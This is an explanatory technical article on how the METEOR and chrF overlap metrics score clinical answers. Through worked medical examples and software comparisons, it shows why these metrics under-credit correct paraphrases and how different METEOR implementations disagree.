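# Why METEOR and chrF Under-Credit Correct Paraphrased Answers in Clinical Question Answering

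## Scoring a written clinical answer against a reference

METEOR and chrF score a text by comparing it with a reference, a second text written by an expert for this purpose. Researchers designed both to evaluate machine translation, METEOR in 2005 and chrF in 2015, and developers of medical language models now also use them to score answers, clinical notes and patient instructions. Each returns a single number that rises as the two texts share more words, for METEOR, or more sequences of letters, for chrF. This is a problem in medicine because two correct statements can share very little wording. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same event but have no words in common.

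Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) illustrate the task with ArchEHR-QA, a collection they describe in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*. They took questions that patients and relatives had posted on a health forum, paired each with a matching hospital note, and had clinicians write an answer of about 75 words from the note. One case appears in full in a companion paper, Soni and Demner-Fushman's *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025). The child of an 88-year-old woman who had hit her head asks whether the antibiotics she got in hospital were necessary. According to the note, her oxygen levels fell, a chest X-ray suggested a developing pneumonia, and she improved once staff started intravenous antibiotics. In 64 words, the clinician explains that the antibiotics were for a lung infection, describes the oxygen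 levels, the X-ray and the recovery, and concludes that the drugs were necessary.

The clinician's 64-word answer is the reference. Twenty-eight AI systems each answered the same question, and three medical students rated each system's answer. An answer with top ratings explains that the antibiotics were for the pneumonia seen on the X-ray, adds that untreated pneumonia could have led to complications, and reports that the patient improved. An answer with bottom ratings for addressing the question claims that no information is available on why she needed the drugs. A metric is useful here if it scores the first answer higher than the second when it can compare them only with the reference.

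### Counting what two texts share

Overlap metrics count the n-grams that an answer shares with a reference. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. For example, "low oxygen levels" contains two word 2-grams, "low oxygen" and "oxygen levels", and "lung" contains two character 3-grams, "lun" and "ung". METEOR and chrF are overlap metrics, as are BLEU and ROUGE, which appear in many of the same papers.

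Precision is the share of the candidate's units that have a match in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's units that have a match in the candidate. In the antibiotics case, if we compare single words, ignoring capitals and punctuation and letting each word match only once, 32 of the good answer's 71 words match words in the clinician's 64-word answer. Its precision is therefore 32/71, or 0.45, and its recall is 32/64, or 0.50. The answer that cites a lack of information has 34 words and 12 matches, so its precision is 0.35 and its recall is 0.19.

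An F-score combines precision (P) and recall (R) through a harmonic mean, F = 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. The good answer gets 0.47 and the uninformative one 0.24. A weighted version, F = (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R), treats recall as β times as important as precision. At β = 2, the uninformative answer drops to 0.21, closer to its poor recall. METEOR and chrF are both based on F-scores, usually weighted toward recall, and METEOR adds a penalty for scattered matches.

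Rank correlation can be used to check a metric against experts. It compares two orderings of the same items and ignores the size of the scores. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, -1 means they are reversed, and values near 0 mean they have little relation. If an expert ranks three answers A, B, C and a metric ranks them A, C, B, two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is not. Kendall's tau is the difference between those counts divided by the number of pairs, so it is (2 - 1)/3, or 0.33. Spearman's rho is based on how far each item moves between the two lists, and is 0.5 here. Soni and Demner-Fushman used ranks instead of raw scores because metrics differ in scale and range, and because people comparing systems mainly want to know their order.

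### From translation to medicine

IBM researchers developed BLEU in 2001 on the principle that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human one, the better it is. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's word sequences that also appear in the reference, for sequences of one to four words, and it penalizes output that is too short. Its designers intended it for whole test sets. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that BLEU leaves out recall and that its averaging method gives a sentence a score of zero if any of the four sequence lengths has no match.

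METEOR was designed to correct weaknesses in BLEU. On the output of seven Chinese-to-English translation systems, its system-level scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.964 with human scores, against 0.817 for BLEU. For individual sentences, METEOR's correlation was only 0.331, even though it was designed to evaluate translation.

Translation suits this kind of counting because the source sentence fixes what the output must contain, so two good translations differ mostly in wording. Banerjee and Lavie also had four reference translations per sentence, which covers some of that variation. By contrast, correct answers to a medical question can differ in both content and phrasing and be equally valid, as Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) point out in *MORQA*, a benchmark of medical questions with several expert answers each.

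One question comes from someone who drops peroxide into an ear to loosen wax, flushes it with warm water, and asks whether this is harmful. The expert discusses washing the outer ear, mineral oil, glycerin, saline and the timing of syringing, but never directly says whether the habit is harmful. A two-line reply that the practice is generally safe with an intact eardrum would arguably serve the person better, but it would match almost nothing in the expert's answer.

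ArchEHR-QA requires the answer to come from the note, but this still leaves a wide choice of what to include within the 75-word limit. An average note excerpt has about 26 sentences, of which the annotators marked 6.6 as essential to the answer and 5.2 as supplementary. The experts did not fully agree on which sentences matter. Clinicians who reviewed the first round of labels changed 23% of them, most often from essential to supplementary.

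In another case from the dataset, a relative asks why surgeons performed an emergency repair on a 59-year-old man's aorta. The clinician and an AI system both give the right reason, a rupture. The clinician adds that an aneurysm is a very serious diagnosis, while the system adds the width of the graft and the cooling technique. The system loses points on precision for its surgical details and on recall for omitting the clinician's remark.

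### Why evaluators still use METEOR and chrF

Human review is slow and not very consistent. To rate 2,800 answers on three criteria, Soni and Demner-Fushman needed 25,200 judgements from 26 medical students. The three raters of each answer agreed unanimously only 40% of the time on how well it addressed the question. METEOR and chrF can score the same 2,800 answers on an ordinary computer in minutes at most, and with fixed software and settings, the same pair of texts always gets the same score. A developer can rerun the test after every change to a system, an advantage that Banerjee and Lavie stressed in 2005.

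The obvious modern alternative to overlap metrics is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. Its grades can change with the prompt and the model version, and Soni and Demner-Fushman describe the results in healthcare so far as mixed. Organisers of shared tasks, in which teams compete on common data, also still use overlap metrics. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), this year's ArchEHR-QA competition scores free-text answers with BLEU and ROUGE, along with several newer metrics.

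A further argument for METEOR and chrF is that they tolerate differences in wording that BLEU and ROUGE penalize. METEOR can match words with the same stem, as well as synonyms from WordNet, a general English lexical database. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example of the reference "The weather is cold today" and the candidate "It is freezing today". Exact matching finds two shared words, for a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.4. If the synonym list links "cold" to "freezing", they rise to 0.75 and 0.6. chrF handles differences in spelling and word endings well, but it gives no credit for this pair because the two words have no letters in common.

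Recent clinical papers carry the argument over to medical text:

- Kamal, Oates and Wan (2025), in *Skin-SOAP*, who generated dermatology notes, credit METEOR with handling clinical paraphrase. They recommend chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts word n-grams, because it tolerates pairs like "carcinoma" and "carcinomas".
- *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*, which scores answers about drugs, prefers METEOR to ROUGE-L for catching variations in phrasing, with "inject" and "injecting" as its example of stemming.
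- *RAMoEA-QA* (2026), on questions about respiratory recordings, presents METEOR as robust to alternate word forms.
- *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which used METEOR on 3,621 sets of discharge instructions, calls it particularly valuable for medical terms such as "hypertension" and "high blood pressure".

The examples about word endings are sound, but the one about hypertension is doubtful because the original METEOR matches each word to at most one other word, so it cannot pair one word with three. Synonym matching also helps only when the synonym list includes the terms used, and WordNet was not made for clinicians. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* instead uses a word-overlap score that relies on the Unified Medical Language System, a large thesaurus that links medical vocabularies. The researchers added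 further processing because the range of medical synonyms complicates any count of shared terms.

### Low scores and wrong rankings

Critics of overlap metrics complain that correct answers get low scores and that correct answers rank below worse ones, two complaints that are easy to confuse.

Written clinical text often scores low against a reference. When Kamal and colleagues compared notes from four systems with a dermatologist's notes on three cases, METEOR scores were between 0.17 and 0.25 out of 1, and chrF++ scores between 37 and 48 out of 100. An LLM judge gave the same systems 18 to 20 out of 20, though such a judge may well be generous. Across the 28 systems in ArchEHR-QA, average BLEU against the clinicians' answers ranged from 0.6 to 8.4 out of 100, while the students judged the answer full and direct in 45.5% of their assessments.

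Penalizing rewording does little harm to a comparison on its own. If every answer loses about the same amount, the scores all drop but the order stays the same. In the antibiotics case, the good answer got a mediocre F-score of 0.47, but the uninformative one got 0.24. The harm comes when someone reads a score as a grade. The study of drug information describes ROUGE-L scores from 0.1 to 0.7 as acceptable, depending on length and complexity, and a range that wide is of very little help in judging an answer.

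A metric can misrank answers when it penalizes rewording more in some answers than in others. Suppose experts would give 1.0 to a correct paraphrase and 0.6 to an answer with a serious error. If the metric deducts 0.4 from each for wording, the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, and the order is right. But if it deducts 0.5 from the paraphrase and nothing from the flawed answer, which keeps close to the reference's phrasing, the scores are 0.5 and 0.6, and the flawed answer ranks higher. The metric is then invalid for choosing between those answers, and rescaling the scores would not correct the order.

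In the antibiotics case, comparing only each candidate's opening sentence with the clinician's opening sentence is enough to reverse the ranking. The uninformative answer then gets an F-score of 0.59 and the good one 0.54. Both sentences repeat most of the clinician's phrase about antibiotics during the hospital stay and have ten matching words, but the good answer scores lower because its sentence also mentions the X-ray and its date.

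Yim and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored higher than doctors on BLEU and ROUGE-L when answering wound-care questions in English, although experts rated the doctors' answers higher. They held out one doctor's answer and scored it against two colleagues' answers, then scored GPT-4o's answers against all three doctors'. In English, the doctors scored 0.047 on BLEU and 0.435 on ROUGE-L, while GPT-4o scored 0.062 and 0.450. The experts accepted 97.5% of their colleagues' answers but gave GPT-4o a score of 0.86. In Chinese, the doctors scored 0.23 on ROUGE-L and GPT-4o scored 0.50, but the human expert gave GPT-4o only 0.66.

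The comparison favours GPT-4o because a third reference gives a candidate more chances to match. That could account for the small gap in English, but it is less likely to explain a ROUGE-L score that more than doubles in Chinese. Yim and colleagues did not run METEOR or chrF in this test, so it is unclear whether METEOR's synonym matching or chrF's letter-sequence matching would have given the doctors' wording more credit.

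## How METEOR computes a score

Banerjee and Lavie's original procedure pairs words in the candidate with words in the reference, then turns the pairs into a score. Later versions changed the details, sometimes enough to halve or double a score.

For example, the reference answer might be "Stop ibuprofen because it can damage the kidneys" and the candidate answer "Discontinue ibuprofen since NSAIDs are nephrotoxic". NSAIDs (nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs) are the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, and "nephrotoxic" means toxic to the kidneys. The candidate is more technical but gives the same instruction for the same reason, so a clinician would mark it correct.

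### Pairing the words

METEOR first builds an alignment, a set of word pairs in which each word can belong to only one pair. It does this in three stages, each using only the words that are still unpaired.

1. The exact stage pairs identical words. Here it finds "ibuprofen" in both sentences.
2. The stem stage pairs words that become identical once the Porter stemmer, a set of rules for removing English word endings, has shortened them. It would pair "kidney" with "kidneys", but it finds nothing new here.
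3. The synonym stage pairs words that appear together in a WordNet synonym set. Open English Wordnet (2024), a current edition of the database, lists "discontinue" and "stop" in one set, with the definition "put an end to a state or an activity", so METEOR pairs them.

The synonym stage matches words without regard to context. Two words match if any sense of one is in the same synonym set as any sense of the other, which Banerjee and Lavie called a poor man's way of detecting synonyms. For example, the set that contains "discontinue" and "stop" also contains "break", so an answer that began "Break ibuprofen tablets in half" would get as much credit for its first word as one that began "Discontinue".

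If a word occurs more than once, there may be several possible alignments. METEOR chooses the one with the most pairs and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest crossings. Two pairs cross when their words appear in opposite orders in the two texts. For example, if the candidate is "the kidneys" and the reference is "the kidneys and the liver", the candidate's "the" could pair with either "the" in the reference. METEOR pairs it with the first, because pairing it with the second would cross the "kidneys" pair. The ibuprofen example involves no such choice and has two pairs, "discontinue" with "stop" and "ibuprofen" with itself.

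### From pairs to a score

Two of the candidate's six words have a match, so precision (P) is 2/6, or 0.333. Two of the reference's eight words have one, so recall (R) is 2/8, or 0.25. METEOR combines them as

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

This is the weighted F-score with β = 3, a harmonic mean with 90% of the weight on recall. Recall gets more weight because Lavie and colleagues had found in earlier work that it mattered more than precision for agreement with human judges. Here the F-score is 0.256, barely above the recall. Precision has so little influence that the candidate would score slightly higher if it ended after "Discontinue ibuprofen" and gave no reason.

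So far the order of the words has played no part. METEOR accounts for it by grouping the matched words into chunks, runs that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and by using as few chunks as possible. In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the candidate is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience". All six candidate words match, but the extra "then" splits them into two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". The penalty is

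Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

and the final score is Fmean × (1 − Penalty).

With two chunks and six matches, the penalty is 0.5 × (1/3)³, or about 0.02, and the sentence about the president scores 0.85. Because the ratio is cubed, the penalty stays small until the matches are badly scattered. The score falls by about 6% when there are half as many chunks as matches, and by 50%, the maximum, when no two matched words are adjacent.

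In the ibuprofen example, the two matched words open both sentences and form one chunk. The penalty is 0.5 × (1/2)³ = 0.0625, so the correct answer scores 0.256 × 0.9375 = 0.24, about a quarter of the available credit.

When there are several references, METEOR scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score. A second reference such as "Discontinue NSAIDs, which are nephrotoxic" would greatly raise this candidate's score. However, METEOR cannot combine matches from two references, so an answer that takes half its wording from each gets credit for only one half.

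### The equivalences METEOR missed

Four of the candidate's words have no match, for different reasons.

"Since" and "because" are interchangeable here, but WordNet contains only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and has no entry for either conjunction.

"NSAIDs" corresponds to "it" in the reference. Both refer to the drug, one by its class and the other by a pronoun, but METEOR does not resolve pronouns. "NSAIDs" could not have matched "ibuprofen" either, even if that word had still been available. HyperDic, an online dictionary with WordNet's data, lists NSAID as a broader term than ibuprofen, not a synonym. The same entry lists Advil and Motrin as synonyms, so METEOR can match a brand name to the drug. However, clinicians often switch between a drug and its class, and synonym sets do not link the two.

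The miss that lowers the score most is "nephrotoxic", which replaces three words in the reference, "damage the kidneys". The WordNet entry in Kamus SABDA's *nephrotoxic*, a page on an Indonesian dictionary site, has one sense, "toxic to the kidney", and no synonyms. That definition would connect the two sentences, but METEOR checks only whether words share a synonym set. The last unmatched word, "are", only supplies the verb that "nephrotoxic" needs and has no real counterpart in the reference.

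A better thesaurus would fix only part of this. If it linked "since" to "because" and "nephrotoxic" to "kidneys", the candidate would have four matches in two chunks, with a precision of 0.667, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.48. "Damage" and "the" would still count as missing, because "nephrotoxic" can pair with only one word. Even with these generous synonyms, the answer would lose about half of the possible score because it says the same thing in fewer words.

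### The 2005 validation

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on machine translations into English, using 920 Chinese sentences translated by seven systems and 664 Arabic sentences translated by six. Two judges rated every translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy and for fluency, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

Across the seven Chinese systems, METEOR's overall scores reached a correlation of 0.964, compared with 0.941 for recall alone and 0.752 for precision alone. Most of METEOR's advantage over BLEU therefore came from counting recall, and synonyms and chunks contributed little. With only seven systems, differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

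For single sentences, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.347 on the Arabic data and 0.331 on the Chinese. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in the ratings that the scores account for, 12% and 11%. The correlations were low partly because the ratings were noisy, since the judges often disagreed about a sentence. When Banerjee and Lavie used ratings that a group at the MITRE Corporation had adjusted for this, the correlations rose to 0.403 and 0.365, which is still weak for judging whether a single text is good.

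They also ran METEOR with some of its stages switched off:

| Stages | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Exact only | 0.312 | 0.293 |
| Exact and stem | 0.329 | 0.318 |
| Exact, stem and synonym | 0.347 | 0.331 |

Adding synonyms to exact and stem matching raised the correlation by 0.018 on the Arabic data and 0.013 on the Chinese. Some clinical papers recommend METEOR because it recognizes synonyms, but the measured benefit of this feature in the original study was small. The test covered only translation, so it provides no direct evidence about answers to medical questions.

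### Paraphrase tables and tuned weights

Matching only single words was a weakness. *METEOR-NEXT and the METEOR Paraphrase Tables* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2010) added a fourth kind of match, between phrases of any length that appear together in a table of paraphrases.

They built the table automatically from translated texts, assuming that two English phrases with the same foreign translation probably mean the same thing. Suppose "kidney damage" is translated as a certain French phrase half of the time, and that French phrase is translated as "renal damage" a fifth of the time. The probability that "renal damage" paraphrases "kidney damage" through this French phrase is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The program adds up these probabilities for every foreign phrase that links the two and drops pairs with a total below 0.01. It also drops phrases that consist only of very common words.

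The English table has 6.2 million phrase pairs. It could in principle link "nephrotoxic" to "damage the kidneys", which a list of single words cannot do. However, it was built mainly from translated European Parliament proceedings, United Nations documents and news commentary. To limit its size, Denkowski and Lavie also kept only phrases that occurred in a set of about 20,000 sentences from translation competitions. A specialist medical term is unlikely to appear in both sets of texts, so the table's size is a poor guide to how well it covers clinical language.

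Even in translation, the paraphrase table helped only slightly. Denkowski and Lavie took pairs of English translations that human judges had ranked and counted how often METEOR ranked them the same way. Its ranking matched the judges' 61.9% of the time without paraphrases and 62.9% with them.

*Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes the fuller scoring method of Meteor 1.5, which differs from the 2005 version in three ways that matter here.

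METEOR gives less credit for inexact matches. With the English settings, an exact match counts 1.0, a synonym 0.8, and a stem or paraphrase match 0.6. It also gives content words three times the weight of function words such as "the" and "of", which it identifies by their high frequency. Both weightings apply to precision and recall. Precision is the total weight of the candidate's matched words divided by the total weight of all its words, and recall is the same ratio for the reference.

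Third, Denkowski and Lavie tuned the parameters to human rankings of translations instead of setting them by hand. The formulas became

Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

Penalty = γ × (chunks / matches)^β

where β is now the exponent of the penalty and has nothing to do with the β of the F-score. The 2005 formulas correspond to α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. In the manual, Denkowski, in *Meteor 1.5*, gives the English defaults as 0.85, 0.2 and 0.6.

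Lowering β from 3 to 0.2 makes the penalty heavy even for well-ordered matches, because raising a fraction to the power 0.2 brings it close to 1. For two matches in one chunk, as in the ibuprofen example, the penalty rises from 6% to 52%. If the paraphrase table adds no matches and "it", "can", "the" and "are" count as function words, the candidate scores about 0.15 in Meteor 1.5, down from 0.24 under the 2005 formula. If the table did pair "nephrotoxic" with "damage the kidneys", the score would rise only to 0.25, about the same as under the 2005 formula.

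On English translations from a 2013 competition, the tuned version of METEOR agreed with human rankings better than BLEU did, with a sentence-level Kendall's tau of 0.214 against 0.124. It was still far from reliable for a single sentence.

The manual's sample output also shows how common each kind of match is. In a translation of 61,600 words, METEOR matched 45,535. Of these, 81% are exact matches, 15% paraphrases, 2% synonyms and 1% stems. More than half of the exact matches are function words. METEOR therefore mostly counted identical words in this sample, although it is often described as a metric that does not depend on exact wording.

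### The NLTK version

Many researchers work in Python and use the METEOR function in the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a free library, instead of Meteor 1.5, which is a Java program. The NLTK function has only the three original stages, with no paraphrase table and no separate weight for function words. Krishna, in *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*, sets the defaults to α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5, which gives the 2005 formulas exactly. Hugging Face (2020), a company that distributes widely used machine-learning software, includes METEOR in its evaluation library by calling the NLTK function with the same defaults.

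NLTK gives the ibuprofen candidate only 0.06, however, because its function passes unmatched words from the stem stage to the synonym stage in their shortened form. "Discontinue" becomes "discontinu", which is not in WordNet, so the program finds no synonyms for it. Only "ibuprofen" matches. Precision is 0.167, recall is 0.125, and a single match is always its own chunk, so the penalty is the full 50%.

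Whether NLTK matches a synonym therefore depends partly on spelling. Stemming leaves "quit" and "break" unchanged, and NLTK matches both to "stop". Stemming turns "cease" into "ceas", so NLTK doesn't match it, just as it doesn't match "discontinue". In this case NLTK misses the two words a doctor would be more likely to write and matches "break", which has the wrong meaning.

Capital letters cause a similar problem. The program converts both texts to lower case but leaves WordNet's synonyms as they are. "Advil" in the candidate therefore matches "ibuprofen" in the reference, but the reverse fails because the program compares the reference's "advil" with WordNet's "Advil". The program also skips any synonym of more than one word, so it could not use "heart attack".

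NLTK also chooses between alignments differently. According to its documentation, it picks the alignment with the fewest crossings, but the code goes through the candidate backwards and pairs each word with the last available match in the reference. For "the kidneys" against "the kidneys and the liver", it picks the second "the", which breaks a two-word phrase into two chunks, and returns 0.21, whereas the 2005 rule gives 0.40. Long answers repeat words like "the" and "of" many times, so this shortcut can split phrases in many places.

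Meteor 1.5 instead prefers the alignment with the fewest chunks. NLTK's *Sample usage for meteor* includes a test case that compares "on the mat sat the cat" with "The cat sat on the mat" and expects a score of 0.5. The fewest-crossings rule also gives 0.5, because it leaves all six words in separate chunks. Matching each "the" to the one before the same noun would give three chunks and, with the same penalty formula, a score of 0.94.

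Punctuation also affects the score. Hugging Face splits each text into words and punctuation marks before scoring, and NLTK counts a full stop as a word. A matching full stop therefore counts as much as a matching drug name. If both ibuprofen sentences end with a full stop, the candidate's score rises from 0.06 to 0.11.

The score also depends on the NLTK version. Before version 3.6.3, released in September 2021, NLTK could match the same word twice, once by its stem and again as a synonym, which pushed some scores above 1. The change log lists the correction as a fix for a "large error in METEOR score". Papers from before the fix may report inflated scores.

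The versions compare as follows:

| | 2005 algorithm | NLTK and Hugging Face | Meteor 1.5, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of match | Exact, stem, synonym | Exact, stem, synonym | Exact, stem, synonym, paraphrase |
| Function words | Same weight as content words | Same weight as content words | One third of the weight |
| Share of weight on recall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Penalty | 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³ | 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³ | 0.6 × (chunks/matches)^0.2 |
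| Choice of alignment | Fewest crossings | Last available match | Fewest chunks |
| Ibuprofen candidate | 0.24 | 0.06 | About 0.15 |

### Papers that do not state their version

Readers usually cannot tell which variant of METEOR a paper used. The GitHub user cluebbers searched a collection of computational linguistics papers up to September 2022 for *Meh-Tricks*, a student project at the University of Göttingen, and found 1,613 that mention METEOR. None listed the parameters, and only 34% named a software package. Cluebbers judged 23% to be reproducible in their use of METEOR. The search was automatic and may have included a few papers about meteors, but that would hardly change the results.

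The project then used eight packages to score the same set of summaries, which were the first three sentences of each of about 13,000 news articles. NLTK and Hugging Face both gave an average of 0.382. Four packages that run the original Java program gave between 0.217 and 0.221, a fifth gave 0.167, and another package gave 0.332. A researcher could therefore raise a score from 0.22 to 0.38 just by changing the software. By comparison, the highest and lowest METEOR scores among the four systems in the dermatology study by Kamal and colleagues differed by only 0.08.

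cluebbers considers the paraphrases, word weights and ranking-based tuning of Meteor 1.5 the main causes, and the differences in α, β and γ slight. The penalty probably matters more than this implies. In the manual's sample output, Meteor 1.5 reduces an Fmean of 0.65 to a final score of 0.32. With the 2005 parameters, the same matches and chunks would give 0.62.

Many of the Java wrappers derive from *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), a project for evaluating image captions. One later adaptation, by Sivanath, starts Meteor 1.5 with its English settings and text normalization. Following Banerjee and Lavie, the COCO project scores a whole system by adding up the matches and word counts over all texts and applying the formula once, whereas Hugging Face scores each text and takes the mean. Suppose a 10-word answer matches its reference perfectly and a 90-word answer matches nothing in its 90-word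 reference. The mean is 0.5, but the pooled score is 0.1, because the long answer contributes nine times as many words.

According to cluebbers, papers that use NLTK's METEOR tend to cite the publication on Meteor 1.5, which describes paraphrase tables and weights that NLTK lacks. A reader who follows the citation would wrongly conclude that the metric can match whole phrases.

Some recent papers are more careful. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) names the NLTK function, its default parameters, the method of splitting text into words and the use of WordNet synonyms. *HeuFouFT* (2026), on a method for adapting language models, also gives the defaults 0.9, 3 and 0.5, but its printed formula matches no version of METEOR and has no count of chunks. With those defaults, the formula gives 0.26 for a text with no matches and 0.39 for a perfect one, although the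 paper describes the scale as running from 0 to 1. The paper's reported scores may well come from a standard package, but a reader cannot check them against the formula.

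## How chrF computes a score

chrF has no alignment, stemmer or synonym list. Popović (2015), in *CHRF*, proposed it as a translation metric that needs nothing except the two texts. It counts the short sequences of letters that they share, so a word with a different ending or spelling still earns most of the credit, while a synonym from a different root earns almost none.

### Counting letter sequences

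The calculation has four steps.

1. Delete the spaces from both texts.
2. List every character n-gram of length 1 to 6 in each text.
3. For each length, work out the precision and the recall, then average each of them over the six lengths.
4. Combine the average precision (P) and the average recall (R) into an F-score.

The formula is

chrF = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A character sequence that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as one match. chrF also uses the weighted F-score, usually with β = 2, which favours recall. Most software multiplies the result by 100 to give a scale from 0 to 100.

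Popović tried maximum sequence lengths of 4, 6 and 10 characters and found the best agreement with human judges at 6. Counting spaces as characters did not improve agreement, so Popović removed them, which means some sequences cross word boundaries.

Suppose the reference is "kidney failure" and the candidate is "renal failure", which means the same thing. Without spaces, they become "kidneyfailure" (13 letters) and "renalfailure" (12 letters).

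| Length | Sequences in candidate | Sequences in reference | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 0.444 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| Average | | | | 0.483 | 0.438 |

With β = 2, the score is 5 × 0.483 × 0.438 / (4 × 0.483 + 0.438) = 0.447, or about 45 out of 100.

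Nearly all of this comes from the word "failure", which accounts for 27 of the 29 matches. The other two are the single letters "e" and "n", which "renal" and "kidney" share. Without its first word, the candidate would score 47, about two points higher. "Heart failure", which names the wrong organ, scores 43, only about one point lower than the candidate.

### Credit for spelling

In the second example, the reference "hypertension" and the candidate "high blood pressure" have no words in common. Eight single letters match (h, i, o, p, r, s and two e's), but no sequence of two or more letters does, so precision and recall are zero for the five longer lengths. Averaged over all six lengths, precision is 8/17 divided by 6, or 0.078, and recall is 8/12 divided by 6, or 0.111, which gives a score of about 10.

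Those 10 points don't reflect meaning. "Pneumonia" shares six single letters and the pair "on" with "hypertension", so it scores 10.4 against it, slightly more than the correct paraphrase's 10.3.

chrF works much better when the two texts use forms of the same word:

| Candidate | Reference | Difference | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| blood stream | bloodstream | Space | 100 |
| carcinomas | carcinoma | Ending | 97 |
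| carcinoma | carcinomas | Ending | 88 |
| hemorrhage | haemorrhage | Spelling | 79 |
| arthritis | osteoarthritis | Part of a compound | 61 |
| renal failure | kidney failure | One synonym | 45 |
| high blood pressure | hypertension | Different roots | 10 |
| heart attack | myocardial infarction | Different roots | 6 |

The scores in the two rows for "carcinoma" differ because chrF weights recall more heavily than precision. A missing "s" in the candidate lowers recall, so it reduces the score more than an extra "s", which lowers only precision.

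A metric that compares whole words without a stemmer would give "carcinomas" no credit against "carcinoma". The chrF metric gives credit for this pair only because the spellings are nearly the same. It cannot match a lay term of English origin to a technical term built from Greek or Latin, and it gives high scores to similarly spelled terms with opposite meanings, such as "hypotension" and "hypertension".

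The ibuprofen sentences from the discussion of METEOR show the same limit in a longer text. chrF gives "Discontinue ibuprofen since NSAIDs are nephrotoxic" about 26 out of 100 against "Stop ibuprofen because it can damage the kidneys". This is close to the 0.24 from the 2005 version of METEOR, but the two metrics give credit for different matches. METEOR matched "discontinue" with "stop", which chrF cannot do. Apart from "ibuprofen", chrF matches only 20 single letters and three pairs of letters.

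chrF seems to work in translation because it tolerates differences in word endings and spelling. Popović (2016), in *CHRF deconstructed*, compared it with the same kind of F-score computed on sequences of one to four words. Among English-to-Serbian translations that human judges had given the top rating, the standard deviation was 25.0 points for the word-based scores and 7.7 for the chrF scores. chrF gave these equally good translations fairly similar scores, while the word-based metric scored some of them far too low.

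That test had only about 200 sentences, and Serbian words take many endings. The gap was much smaller on a much larger English-to-Spanish set, where the standard deviations for the top rating were 21.7 and 17.3. English has fewer endings than either language, so an English medical answer probably gains less from chrF than these results suggest.

### The 2015 validation

Popović tested chrF on translations from WMT, a yearly competition for machine translation systems, with the fullest results for the 2014 round. To collect human judgements for that round, the organisers had annotators rank five systems' translations of the same source sentence, with ties allowed (Macháček and Bojar, 2014, *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task*). Each ranking gave ten pairs of translations, and a metric did well if it ordered the translations in each pair as the annotator had.

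At that time Popović had tried only β = 1 and β = 3, not today's 2. The results were:

| | chrF, β = 1 | chrF, β = 3 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole systems (Pearson correlation) | 0.805 | 0.857 | 0.822 |
| Single sentences, into English (Kendall's tau) | 0.338 | 0.343 | 0.354 |
| Single sentences, from English (Kendall's tau) | 0.314 | 0.331 | 0.306 |

For whole systems, chrF with β = 3 had the highest correlation of the three, and BLEU's was 0.845. But one of the ten translation directions lowered METEOR's average a lot. Macháček and Bojar report that METEOR's correlation was 0.457 for Hindi into English, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for French, German and Czech into English. If METEOR had reached 0.90 for Hindi, its average would have been about 0.87, higher than chrF's. chrF's lead in the top row is therefore weak evidence of how the metrics compare on English text in general.

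In the single-sentence results for translation into English, which are the most relevant to English medical answers, METEOR was slightly ahead of both versions of chrF. None of these figures is high. A tau of 0.343 means the metric agreed with the annotators on about 67% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The task was also easier than scoring medical answers, because all five translations came from the same source sentence and the annotators never had to compare answers that gave different but equally valid advice.

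chrF has held up surprisingly well in translation since then. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared dozens of metrics and LLM judges on 14 language pairs with reference translations. For single passages, chrF was in the second-best group and agreed with the human ratings on 55% of pairs. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model and the best of the 12 general-purpose language models at this, managed 49%. For ranking whole systems the order was reversed, with agreement of 0.849 for GPT-4.1 and 0.789 for chrF.

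There are reasons to be cautious about chrF's result for single passages. The language models graded without seeing the reference, which chrF always uses. The organisers also limited the human ratings to the half of the source texts whose translations varied most, as measured by chrF itself, which may have favoured chrF. Lavie and colleagues had no firm explanation for why simple metrics did so well, but suggested that the unusually long and difficult texts played a part.

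### Choosing β and adding words

The first paper's choice of β = 3 was arbitrary. In the 2016 paper, Popović tried 11 values of β, from 1/6 to 6, on 20 sets of translations from two WMT rounds. The average tau was 0.330 at β = 1/6, 0.365 at 1, 0.370 at 2 and 0.367 at 6. Weighting precision more heavily clearly made chrF worse, but the choice among values that favour recall hardly mattered.

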